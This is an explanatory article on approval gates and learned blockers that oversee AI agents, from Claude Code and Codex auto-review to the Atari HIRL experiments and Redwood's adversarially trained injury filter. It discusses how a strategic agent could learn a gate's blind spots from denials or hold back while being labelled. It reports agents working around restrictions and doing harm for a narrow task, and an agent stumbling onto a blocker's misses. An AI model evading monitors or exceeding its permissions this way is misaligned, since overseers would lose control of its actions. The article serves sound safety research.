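# Approval gates for language-model agents and monitors trained on overseers' decisions

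## How an approval gate works and what its decisions can teach

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in steps by calling tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or an email account. Its actions change files, send messages and reach other people's systems, so developers usually add an approval gate, a step at which a proposed action waits until a person or a model allows or denies it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask the user to approve individual operations while the agent runs.

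Until 2026, the gate was nearly always a person. That August, the AI company Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that a model would approve actions by default on most plans of its coding agent. The idea of training a model on a person's decisions is older. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) recorded a human's vetoes in Atari video games, trained a classifier on them and let the classifier veto in the human's place. How far the idea extends to agents that can type any command depends on what a decision at the gate records.

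### One tool call, from proposal to outcome

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) includes examples adapted from the company's internal incident log. In one, a developer asked an agent to "clean up old branches" in a code repository. Branches are named lines of work, some of which exist only on the developer's own machine and others on a server that the whole team uses. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them.

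That command is a tool call, meaning one action with its arguments, and it has not run yet. The model only produces text that names a tool and fills in the arguments. A gate is possible because an ordinary program around the model reads that text and either runs the command or doesn't. Anthropic stresses in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that this program enforces the permission rules, while prompt instructions only shape what the model attempts.

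Most calls never reach the gate, which is a classifier in auto mode and the user in manual mode. Anthropic documents a fixed order of checks for auto mode, in which the first match applies. The user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require asking first, settle some calls. Read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder then mostly go ahead. Nearly everything else goes to the gate. Listing the branches would go ahead as a read-only action, but the deletion would not.

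If the gate allows the deletion, the program deletes the branches from the server and returns the output to the agent. If the gate denies it, the agent receives the refusal with a reason, which in most sessions is just the name of the rule the call broke. The agent can then try something milder, such as showing the developer a list and asking which branches to delete. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A gate can also fail without reaching a decision, in which case the action is usually blocked. *Agent approvals & security*, OpenAI's manual for its coding agent Codex, specifies that an action does not run when the reviewing model times out or returns an answer the program cannot parse.

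The overseer is the person whose decisions count as the standard, here the developer and in other settings a reviewer or an auditor. A model at the gate is in effect guessing what the overseer would have decided, and it can seldom tell from the text of the command alone. Anthropic's engineers would block the branch deletion because the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the developer may have meant only the local copies. The same deletion would be fine if the developer had named those branches. Wang and colleagues give the example of deleting all temporary files in a project folder. The right decision depends on how the user's project is laid out and how the user works, so a list of forbidden commands can't determine it.

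Unlike an approval gate, a sandbox limits which files, networks and commands an agent can reach, whatever anyone has approved. OpenAI separates the two in Codex, where a sandbox mode sets what the agent can technically do and an approval policy sets when it must ask first. Anthropic explains that a useful sandbox has to cover both files and network, because a compromised agent could send out secret keys over an open network, or use an open file system to escape the sandbox and gain network access. The advantage of a sandbox is that it involves no guess about intent, whereas Anthropic concedes that any probabilistic defence has a miss rate above zero. But a sandbox is a blunt control. An agent that may publish its finished work to the team's server needs a connection to that server, and it could use the same connection to delete a branch.

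All of this happens before the action, but review can also come later. A monitor is a model that reads an agent's actions, during or after a run, and flags suspicious ones for a person or another model to examine. For example, Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, based on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Later review can take into account how things turned out, for instance that a colleague was still using one of the branches. It suits edits that version control can reverse, and Claude Code has a mode in which the user lets edits through and inspects them afterwards. A monitor that reads the finished run can report an irreversible deletion but can't prevent it.

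### Three uses of one veto

If the developer vetoes the deletion, the veto stops it, and most gates use a veto only for that. A veto can also penalize the agent during training and provide a labeled example for a classifier. The scheme that Saunders and colleagues built for Atari uses vetoes in all three ways. At each step the human sees the current state of the game, *s*, and the action the agent proposes, *a*. If the pair looks catastrophic, the human sends a safe action, *a\**, to the game instead. The agent receives a penalty, *r\**, in place of its normal reward, so that training discourages such proposals. The program also stores the pair (*s*, *a*) with a label for whether the human blocked it. These labeled pairs train a classifier, called the blocker, to veto actions itself.

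With language agents, the three uses tend to be separate. The refusal that Claude Code returns informs the agent for the rest of the session, but by itself it doesn't change the model's weights, so a new session can begin with the same mistake. The gate also doesn't normally supply a safe replacement for the blocked action, so the agent has to find one. The uses are more closely linked in robotics. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on robot learning, describes one method that assigns a negative reward when a human steps in, and another that stores the human's corrective movements as training data for the robot.

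A stored label also contains less information than the decision behind it. "Denied" doesn't record whether the developer objected to the server, to those particular branches or to the timing. The label is useless without the state *s*, which in a video game is a picture of the screen and in a coding session has to include at least what the user asked for. Approvals become labels too, so if a user approves a dangerous action without reading it, that action is labeled "harmless".

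### Counting a gate's mistakes

A gate's false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its recall is the share it catches, so the two add up to one. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. A classifier usually produces a score, and whoever deploys it picks the score above which it blocks. Lowering that threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

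What these rates mean in practice depends on the base rate, the proportion of proposed actions that are dangerous to begin with. Take an invented gate with a false-negative rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and send it 10,000 actions of which 20 are dangerous:

| | 20 dangerous actions | 9,980 harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 18 | about 100 |
| Allowed | 2 | about 9,880 |

Recall is 90%, but only 18 of the roughly 118 blocks, about 15%, stopped anything dangerous. If there were 2 dangerous actions instead of 20, that share would fall below 2% with the same error rates. Overall accuracy doesn't help either, since with 20 dangerous actions, a gate that allowed everything would be right 99.8% of the time and catch none of them.

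Real denials are rare, which limits the data available for training a blocker. OpenAI replaced the approving user in Codex with a second agent. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report a snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewing agent examined the other 720 and denied 7. They call the snapshot illustrative and warn that the ratios depend on the setting. A denial also doesn't prove that an action was dangerous. At that rate, collecting a thousand denials to train a blocker would take about 1.4 million actions.

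Repeated attempts also reduce the gate's effective recall. If the invented gate misses each dangerous attempt with probability 0.1, and an agent tries five variants of the same action, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes independent misses, while a classifier that catches one version will often catch near copies. Still, the risk from repeated attempts is a good reason to count denials and call in a person after a few.

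### Why an imitator runs out of examples

Even a model trained on enough labels to imitate the overseer will meet cases that the labels don't cover. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) is the classic analysis of this problem for models that imitate an expert's actions, such as steering a car in a racing game. An expert who stays on the road provides no examples of getting back onto it, so one small error can put the imitator in a situation the expert never encountered, where it makes more errors. If the imitator errs with probability ε per step in situations that the expert encountered, it can make as many as *T*²ε mistakes over *T* steps. With ε at 1% and a run of 100 steps, independent errors would average one mistake per run, but the bound allows 100, or one at every step.

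Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It first trains a model on the expert's own runs. The model then acts, the expert labels the situations it gets into with what the expert would have done there, and the model is retrained on all the labels collected so far. These steps are repeated. The extra loss then grows in proportion to *T* instead of its square. More exactly, Ross and colleagues bound it by *uT*ε plus a constant, where ε is now the error on situations that the learner itself produces, and *u* is the most that a single wrong step can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. *u* is small when the expert can recover quickly, but it can grow as large as *T* when one wrong step does lasting damage, and the advantage over plain imitation then disappears.

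The squared bound does not carry over directly to a blocker, because the agent proposes the actions and the blocker only judges them. When the agent changes, so do the blocker's cases. This can cause distribution shift, where the cases a classifier receives no longer resemble its training data. Saunders and colleagues point out that this happens while their game-playing agent learns, and again when someone attaches the blocker to a different agent. Like DAgger, they suggest bringing the human back for further periods of oversight as behaviour shifts. For a coding agent, the shift might come from a new model version, or from a new tool that deletes branches by a route that appears in no stored veto. A gate is at least a safe place to gather the new labels, because the overseer can judge a dangerous proposal without anyone running it.

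DAgger takes up the overseer's time, which the blocker was supposed to save. Later versions limit how much they use. *UniIntervene++* mentions one that lets the supervisor choose when to take over and another that ties interventions to novelty and risk. But if people look only at what the blocker stops, they will correct its false alarms and never learn of its misses, so some labels have to come from review after the run. Anthropic used both kinds of evidence to build a 52-case test set of overstepping actions, drawing on sessions in which an employee had denied the action and sessions in which it was flagged later.

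### Why agents propose dangerous actions

The deletion of the branches could have come about in quite different ways. Anthropic's engineers distinguish four causes of dangerous action:

- Overeagerness. The agent understands the task and sincerely tries to do it, but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find. Here, it knows that the branches belong to the team and deletes them anyway for the sake of tidiness.
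- An honest mistake. The agent misjudges how far the action reaches, and takes shared branches for its own.
- Prompt injection. Someone has planted instructions in content the agent reads, such as a file in the repository, and these redirect it from the user's task.
- Misalignment. The agent pursues a goal of its own, and losing those branches serves it.

The command can be identical in all four cases, and the defence in each is to block it. The cases differ in what examples are available for building the gate. Anthropic tuned its classifier to overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had examples of both from internal testing. It wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see misalignment in practice.

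Later disclosures suggest that remark needs qualifying. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, Anthropic traced incidents with its agents partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added milder cases, including one in which a model worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. The company judged these much less severe than the earlier incidents, with minimal real-world effect. A willingness to do harm for an assigned task is not quite a goal of the agent's own, and it doesn't fit neatly under either the first cause or the fourth.

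A strategic agent pursues a goal of its own and takes the gate into account when it chooses what to do. An overeager or mistaken agent doesn't aim its errors at the gate's weak spots, so a false-negative rate of 10% on a fair sample of past errors is a reasonable forecast for the next ones. That rate would be a poor forecast for a strategic agent, which would look for the actions the gate misses. Someone writing a prompt injection can also look for such actions, but the agent receives every denial along with its reason. The feedback that helps an honest agent find a safer route would help a strategic one learn what the gate misses. A strategic agent could also hold back while people are labelling its behaviour, which would leave a blocker with no vetoes of its worst actions to learn from.

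## A blocker trained on human vetoes in Atari games

Saunders and colleagues wanted an agent to learn a task without causing a single serious accident. Their agents used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and shifts towards those that brought the most reward. They used the model-free form, in which the program doesn't model how its surroundings work, so it can learn that an action is disastrous only by trying it or something similar. An agent can make mistakes harmlessly in a simulator, but simulating people accurately is infeasible for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. Starting by copying a careful human is safer, but any departure from the human's behaviour may be unsafe, and further reinforcement learning can bring back dangerous actions. The remaining option was to have a person watch every action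 and step in when needed, like the safety driver in a self-driving car under test. The experiment tested how much of that person's work a classifier could take over.

### The scheme and the handover

Formally, the game is a Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, a reward *R*(*s*, *a*), and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. Without the human, the agent observes *s*, sends *a* to the game and receives *R*(*s*, *a*). The paper's scheme, Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL), puts the human between the agent and the game. After a veto, the next state follows from the safe action *a\**, but the agent receives the penalty *r\** instead of *R*(*s*, *a\**).

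The agent receives a penalty for the blocked action, which never ran, so it can learn to avoid a catastrophe without causing one. Blocking also changes how the game responds to the agent, because choosing "down" now sometimes moves the paddle up. Saunders and colleagues compared blocked agents with agents that only received penalties and did not find that this change made the games harder to learn.

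"Trial without Error" defines an action as catastrophic if the overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the very start of training. A car that drives slowly while it learns is merely performing badly, whereas hitting a pedestrian is catastrophic. HIRL has no other definition, so the human's vetoes determine which actions count as catastrophic. This means nobody has to write a rule, but every mistaken veto becomes part of the standard.

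The blocker is a convolutional neural network, a type suited to images. It takes a colour frame of the game and the proposed action, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Training minimized cross-entropy, a standard loss that on its own does not treat a missed catastrophe as worse than a needless block. The researchers accounted for that difference after training, when they set the threshold score above which the blocker stops an action. They could start with a very low threshold, so that the blocker stopped almost anything suspicious, and raise it until the agent could learn the game.

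The procedure had three phases. For about 4.5 hours, a new agent played a slowed-down game while one of the researchers watched every frame and blocked catastrophic actions. The researchers then paused the game while they trained the blocker and chose its threshold. Once the blocker performed well on labels held out from its training, it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed and no human watching.

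In principle the blocker should also learn which safe action the human would have substituted. Saunders and colleagues avoided this problem with a simple rule for each game. In Pong the replacement was always "up", and in Space Invaders it was the agent's own action with "fire" removed. Road Runner had no fixed replacement, so the agent took its penalty and chose again until the blocker allowed an action. The action scored as least dangerous was always allowed, even if every action looked dangerous.

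### Locally avoidable catastrophes

An agent's deaths in an Atari game do no real harm, so the researchers had to choose which outcomes to treat as catastrophes. They chose only outcomes that the agent could still avoid by changing course just before they happened, which they call locally avoidable. In Pong, for instance, a paddle about to enter a forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen can move up. Losing a point is often not locally avoidable, because the decisive error came hundreds of frames before the ball passed the paddle.

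This restriction made the overseer's job manageable. A person only has to recognise that a locally avoidable catastrophe is imminent and supply an action that averts it, which takes no skill at the game. Preventing other catastrophes would require the person to veto harmless-looking moves because of where they lead, and the blocker would have to learn that foresight from the labels. Evans's slides on the experiment, *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, give the example of a truck speeding on a slippery road. Evans adds that in some Atari games, avoiding every death while still scoring would mean playing very well from the beginning.

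Evans also suggests a partial solution, blocking the agent well before its actions become dangerous. A wide safety margin leaves room for human error and may give the classifier an easier concept to learn. However, it also blocks some harmless actions, and the overseer still has to know roughly where the point of no return is.

The three games also made it easy to collect examples, because all the catastrophes could happen from the start of play. A few hours of watching an unskilled agent early in training produced plenty of them.

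| Game | Declared catastrophe | Result once the blocker took over |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 without oversight to 0.0001 |

Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game, so the two perfect results depended on the oversight. The overseen agents also learned to play Pong and Space Invaders well.

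### What the successful blockers learned

The Space Invaders experiment nearly failed because the overseer's vetoes changed the agent's behaviour, which limited the examples the overseer could collect. The agent starts on the left of the screen, below the first of several barriers. When the overseer blocked it from shooting that barrier, it stayed to the left of it, where it received no penalties. For many episodes it never went under the middle or right barrier, so the overseer had no chance to veto shots at them. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting those examples would have taken 70 hours of labelling. Instead, they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right, and returned to the normal start once the overseer had finished.

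An early draft of the paper, reproduced in Evans's slides, examines what the blocker learned in Pong. The researchers plotted its score against the paddle's distance from the forbidden zone. Because the human had always stepped in, the training data contained no frames below 20 on their distance scale. The blocker had to stop "down" just above 20 without interfering much beyond 23, where blocking would only have hampered the agent. Below 20, it still blocked every "down", though with declining scores, and needlessly blocked most "up" moves. According to the draft, this caution slightly lowered the agent's final score compared with that of an agent that had only been penalized.

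The Pong blocker also worked on agents it had never overseen. Its labels came from an agent trained with A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm at the time. Saunders and colleagues tested it on A3C agents with other network designs and settings, on agents trained with Double DQN, and on an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped every catastrophe in these tests, and the agents could still master the game.

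The "catastrophe-loving" agent is the most striking of these, but it was a limited test. It had learned beforehand, in a modified game, to seek the zone, but not to get past the blocker. Also, the paddle in Pong can only enter the zone by moving down from just above it, so the blocker only needs to recognise that one move.

### The blocker that failed after 16 million frames

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird chased by a coyote. The bird can die in many ways, but on Level 1 it can easily survive by running away. Reinforcement-learning agents had already discovered what the paper calls the Score Exploit, in which an agent dies at the right moment to repeat part of Level 1. It can collect more points there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. The game's reward therefore accidentally favoured the deaths that the blocker was supposed to prevent.

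With the first blocker that the paper analyses in detail, deaths were rare early in training, apart from a few brief spikes. After 16 million frames, however, the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the blocker was still stopping the usual version of the exploit, but the agent had found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the top right corner and waited there for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues suspected that this position looked too different from the training frames for the blocker to detect the danger. They had trained it on 20,000 human-labelled frames, and the failure came after 800 times that many.

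No one had designed the agent to attack the blocker. It varied its behaviour partly at random, and whenever a variation led to a death that the blocker missed, the extra points made the agent more likely to repeat it. The paper describes this as a random search for adversarial examples, meaning inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Over millions of frames, the agent is likely to find even a rare miss, and the miss stops being rare once the agent is rewarded for it. Any false-negative rate measured before this happened would have been far too low.

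The researchers repaired the blocker by spending 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the 20,000 training frames and then retraining it. The average death rate fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, or about one death in every 10,000 frames.

Correcting old labels added no new situations to the training data, so it should not have helped so much if the only problem had been an unfamiliar corner of the screen. Mislabelled frames had evidently weakened the blocker, and the agent's wandering may then have exposed the weakness. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes, but it does make human error look more serious, since a few careless vetoes or approvals can go unnoticed for millions of frames.

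On unfamiliar frames, the blocker blocked too much in Pong, which was harmless, but too little in Road Runner, where the agent died as a result. The training procedure did not determine which of these errors the blocker would make.

### Why a penalty was not enough

The researchers also tested a simpler baseline, which they call reward shaping, that penalizes the agent for catastrophes instead of blocking them. A human blocked catastrophes at first. After that nobody blocked them, but the agent received a large penalty for each one. In Pong and Road Runner the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so it could never gain by causing a catastrophe to score later points. The Space Invaders baseline was weaker because the learning algorithm there cut every reward to plus or minus one.

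Such an agent has to cause some catastrophes to learn from them. Ideally the catastrophe rate would then fall quickly to zero, but in all three games it appeared to level off above zero. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the blocked Pong agent still proposed a catastrophic action after it had mastered the game. They varied whether the agent continued to learn and whether it chose its actions with some randomness or always took the one it rated highest.

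| Attempted catastrophes per episode of Pong (standard error) | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Some randomness in its choices | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always takes its top-rated action | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

Removing the randomness while learning continued raised the catastrophe rate, so randomness was probably not the main cause. Switching learning off lowered the rate, which suggests that continued training was making the agent forget what it had learned. The probability that the agent gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3, long after it had mastered the game.

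This is called catastrophic forgetting, where a neural network loses old knowledge as it trains on new data. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, describe how it leads to repeated accidents. Many agents learn from a store of recent experience. Once an agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, it stops adding examples of it to the store, and the old ones eventually drop out. Nothing then keeps the network's estimate of the dangerous action low, and the agent drifts back towards that action until it has another accident. Keeping all past experience helps little, because the catastrophes shrink to a tiny share of the training data.

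Lipton and colleagues also proposed a remedy, a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe is likely within a set number of steps. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, and its store of dangerous states never runs out. The method multiplies the network's prediction by a chosen factor and subtracts the result from the value the agent learns to expect. On their toy problems, the agents learned to avoid catastrophe indefinitely. But the network can only discourage dangerous actions, not stop them, and it needs some catastrophes to learn from.

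HIRL's blocker avoids forgetting more simply, because its training ends before it takes over. But it has to keep running for as long as the agent learns. The Pong agent kept attempting a catastrophe about once every 100,000 frames, and only the blocker stopped these attempts from succeeding. The blocker might not be needed after training. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders says that the finished agent should avoid proposing blocked actions and be safe to deploy. The table supports this only for a Pong agent that has stopped learning and no longer chooses actions at random.

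### The cost of human labels

A scheme that saves labour after the handover is useful only if someone can afford the labour before it. To estimate that cost, Saunders and colleagues start from the total time *C* that a person spends watching, which is the time per observation multiplied by the number of observations:

*C* = *t* × *N*<sub>all</sub>

What the blocker needs, however, is enough examples of catastrophes. Call that number *N*, and let ρ be the ratio of all observations to catastrophic ones. To collect *N* catastrophes, the overseer has to watch ρ × *N* observations, so:

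*C* = *t* × ρ × *N*

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 catastrophes were enough to train the blocker. The estimated oversight time is therefore 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, which is close to the roughly four hours the overseer spent.

Both ρ and *N* were unusually small, because the forbidden zone is simple enough for the network to learn from few examples and a new agent enters it constantly. After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to stay away and ρ had risen to around 100,000. If the overseer had started with an agent that already behaved this well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days without a break, or 333 working days of eight hours. Even at 0.1 seconds per observation, which the paper takes as the least a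 person could need, the work would last two weeks around the clock.

The formula implies that a well-behaved agent takes more human labor to oversee in this way than a reckless one. The blocker needs examples of danger in either case, and a well-behaved agent provides few of them.

Catastrophes that appear late in a game present the same difficulty. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores many rooms with ledges, and the algorithms of 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to reach them all. If walking off a ledge counted as a catastrophe, a human overseer would have to watch for at least a year, because a blocker trained on only the first few rooms would have no examples from the others.

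The formula probably understates the human labor needed when catastrophes vary, because it treats all examples as equally useful. In Space Invaders, a blocker trained on a hundred vetoed shots at the left barrier would still have missed some shots at the other two. *N* has to grow with the number of distinct ways to fail, which nobody knows in advance.

Even so, handing oversight from a human to a trained blocker can save a lot of work. In a 2018 conference abstract that omits Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues report that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took 4 hours. They estimate that overseeing all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours. At the labelling rate they report, it would have taken 500 hours, unless the two figures count skipped frames differently.

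### The proposed remedies

Saunders and colleagues concluded that their version of HIRL would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to richer environments, and proposed several ways to reduce the human time required. The most direct is to build classifiers that need fewer examples, which lowers *N*. They also suggested having the overseer explain what made an action catastrophic, instead of only labeling it "blocked" or "allowed". Each label would then take longer, but the blocker might need far fewer.

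Another suggestion is for the overseer to take breaks while the agent is in familiar territory or far from danger, and return when the agent is about to enter a new room. Where the task can wait, the program could block any unfamiliar action and send it to a person to judge later. But whatever mechanism decides when to call the human must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. That mechanism faces much the same problem as the blocker, although it only has to recognise that a situation is new.

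Later theory gives this idea qualified support. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can question a mentor and is designed to maximize its chance of never causing a catastrophe. The paper proves that, in general, any such learner either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause one. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that can be learned when mistakes are recoverable, the rate of questions can fall towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to environments where actions have lasting effects, for learners that can transfer knowledge between similar states. Both results depend on the mentor being learnable, so an overseer whose vetoes follow no learnable pattern would have to stay involved.

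*UniIntervene++* describes a robotics system in which an intervention agent decides when to step in, which correction to make and when to hand control back, with a human as backstop. The agent keeps learning alongside the robot, so it can adapt as the robot's behaviour shifts, which HIRL's frozen blocker could not do. It may, however, lose some of the protection against forgetting that freezing provided.

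The 2017 paper also recommends model-based learning, in which the agent learns to predict the consequences of its actions. It might then avoid a catastrophe it has never experienced, much as chemists avoid substances nobody has ever been exposed to. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) tested a version of this in two small grid worlds. The agent first chose its actions with the help of a learned model while a human vetoed for up to 1,000 steps. A blocker then took over from the human, and ordinary model-free learning followed. In Island Navigation, where the agent must stay out of the water, this agent caused 22 catastrophes during training, compared with 157 for a purely model-free agent with its own blocker and 188 for one with no blocker.

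The model-free blocker caught 96% of the dangerous actions in a held-out test but reduced catastrophes only from 188 to 157. The other blocker caught all of them, and 22 catastrophes still occurred. Prakash and colleagues don't isolate the reason in these comparisons, but distribution shift is plausible, since the agents continued to learn after the human had left. The model-based method produced more accurate blockers from the same amount of labelling. The claim that it also improved average recall is less well supported, because its four reported values average 98%, against 98.5% for the model-free method.

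A learned model can also help with catastrophes that are not locally avoidable. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) had the agent simulate several steps ahead before each action and apply a group of blockers to every simulated state. If the highest predicted risk exceeded a threshold, a planner replaced the action while there was still time. In one test task, the agent has too little acceleration to swerve at the last moment, so a blocker that examines only the present step would react too late. They report fewer catastrophes than with the methods they compared, including a version of HIRL. The approach relies on accurate predictions, which would be hard to make several steps ahead where the consequences depend on other people.

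The remaining proposal is to look for catastrophes on purpose. Saunders and colleagues suggest agents that explore aggressively at first, or that learn to seek out catastrophes in a simulator, so that ρ stays low while the human is watching. More efficient learning algorithms would shorten the human's wait for the agent to encounter every kind of danger, but the agent would also learn to avoid those dangers sooner and provide fewer examples. Evans adds red-teaming, in which people construct cases that the blocker is likely to get wrong and then train it on them. This can happen in a simulator before the real task begins, when mistakes are harmless, but the blocker would then have to transfer to the real task.

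## A text filter trained on contractors' judgments and tested by people trying to defeat it

The Road Runner agent found the weakness in its blocker by chance. Five years after the Atari experiments, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, paid people to find such weaknesses on purpose. Their learned blocker, described in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), judged text instead of game frames. It was a classifier that read sentences a language model had written to continue a story and rejected any in which somebody got hurt.

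The researchers were interested in settings where a single failure could be catastrophic. A model turns an input *x* into an output *y*, and a test *c*(*x*, *y*) equals 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. As in the Atari games, a classifier, *ĉ*(*x*, *y*), has to learn the test from people's labels and then take over the labelling from them, without making the outputs noticeably worse. To stand in for catastrophes, the researchers arbitrarily picked injuries in fan fiction, as something that people without special training could recognise and a small model could learn.

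### The task and its labels

Each input was three sentences from a fan-fiction story. A language model fine-tuned on such stories proposed a fourth. The classifier, a much smaller language model, scored how likely the proposed sentence was to describe an injury. If the score was above the threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another, and it stopped after a hundred rejections. This procedure, called rejection sampling, leaves the story generator unchanged.

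The labelers worked from a written definition. A sentence counted as injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the story had suggested. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted. More than 100 people, mostly contractors, took part, but 25 of them produced over 95% of the labels. Labelers could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure", and the researchers treated "Unsure" as "Yes" during training.

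Most training examples had only one label. For the test data, two people judged each example and a third settled any disagreement. The first two disagreed on 0.4% of ordinary examples, but on 10.2% of those that contractors had written to fool the classifier. The human standard was therefore less clear for the kind of example an opponent would use.

About 2.4% of the generator's sentences, or one in 42, described an injury. To avoid paying for thousands of labels on uneventful text, the researchers picked out story passages that were likely to lead to an injury. This raised the share to 10% of the 166,210 examples in the first training set, which cut ρ in the Atari cost formula from about 42 to 10. They could do this because the stories already existed and could be searched for violent scenes before labelling began.

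### What a strict threshold cost

To set the threshold, the researchers had contractors compare pairs of unfiltered sentences and choose the better continuation. They used these choices to estimate, for any threshold, how often readers would prefer a filtered sentence to an unfiltered one. A rate of 50% would mean that filtering did not reduce quality. The researchers chose the strictest threshold that kept the rate above 48% with 95% confidence. This threshold was about 0.2%, and the filter rejected any sentence that the classifier scored above it.

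At this setting, the classifiers blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences. In use they rejected 50–60% of proposals, presumably because violent scenes needed many more proposals than calm ones. Readers who directly compared filtered and unfiltered sentences still preferred the filtered ones 49.2–49.6% of the time, so filtering barely reduced quality.

The filter could have so many false positives because the system only had to sample another continuation after each one, and a story can continue in many ways. Ziegler and colleagues warn that false positives may do more harm in other tasks, and that even here the loss in quality might grow if the system wrote longer stories one sentence at a time. An agent's task may depend on one particular command, so a gate that blocked a quarter of its harmless commands would be close to useless.

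### Failures on ordinary text

The researchers then tested the filter on 100,033 new examples, of which 2,447 described an injury. The baseline classifier, trained only on ordinary stories, missed two of these.

Those two misses don't translate directly into a failure rate for the whole system. The system keeps drawing until a sentence passes, so a violent scene still produces an output, even if the classifier accepts only one proposal in fifty. In a plain random sample, accepted sentences from such scenes would be too rare. The researchers corrected for this by estimating, for each input *x*, the probability *p*(*x*) that the classifier accepts a proposal. They then gave each accepted sentence the weight *w*(*x*) = 1/*p*(*x*):

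failure rate = Σ *w*(*x*) *c*(*x*, *y*) / Σ *w*(*x*)

Both sums run over the accepted sentences. One from a scene where only a fiftieth of proposals pass counts fifty times.

By this estimate, filtering reduced the rate of injuries from 2.4% to 0.003%. The 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 0.007%, but the researchers think it understates the uncertainty because a few missed examples with large weights could raise the rate considerably. The four classifiers in the study missed four different examples between them, and the researchers considered only one a clear case of injury.

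### Three rounds of opposition

Adversarial training, the technique in the paper's title, did not contribute to the low failure rate. It means finding inputs that a model gets wrong, adding them to its training data with the correct labels, and training it again. The researchers collected such inputs in three rounds.

| Source of the examples | Number added to the training data | Share labelled injurious |
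|---|---|---|
| Contractors writing by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| A language model paraphrasing the contractors' examples | 12,514 | 21% |
| Contractors rewriting text with the help of software | 4,904 | 62% |

A contractor could submit an example if the classifier scored it below 5% and the contractor believed it described an injury. Other people then labelled the example and often disagreed with the contractor. Examples they judged harmless also went into the training data, with that label.

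The contractors were free to write sentences the story generator would almost never produce. This was partly for convenience, but Ziegler and colleagues also wanted to expose every weakness in the classifier, including those no current model would exploit. They thought a powerful misaligned system might one day deliberately try to get past its filter.

To measure the effect, Ziegler and colleagues compared the baseline with three other classifiers, each trained on one more round of data than the one before. They removed as many ordinary examples as each round added, so all four classifiers trained on the same amount of data. Contractors then tried to defeat the classifiers, and the conference version of the paper reports how long they took.

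| Average minutes to find one failure | Baseline | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the software | 13 | 26 |
| Without the software | 20 | 44 |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed to defeat the classifier in both conditions, although the 44-minute figure is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 31 to 67. The final classifier caught most of the examples that had defeated the earlier ones. Examples that defeated the final classifier nearly always defeated the earlier ones too, so the new training had repaired some weaknesses without creating many new ones.

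The table also corrects a claim in the first version of the paper that the software made contractors ten times as fast. That claim was based on an informal trial with one person. In the larger comparison, the software made contractors 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast.

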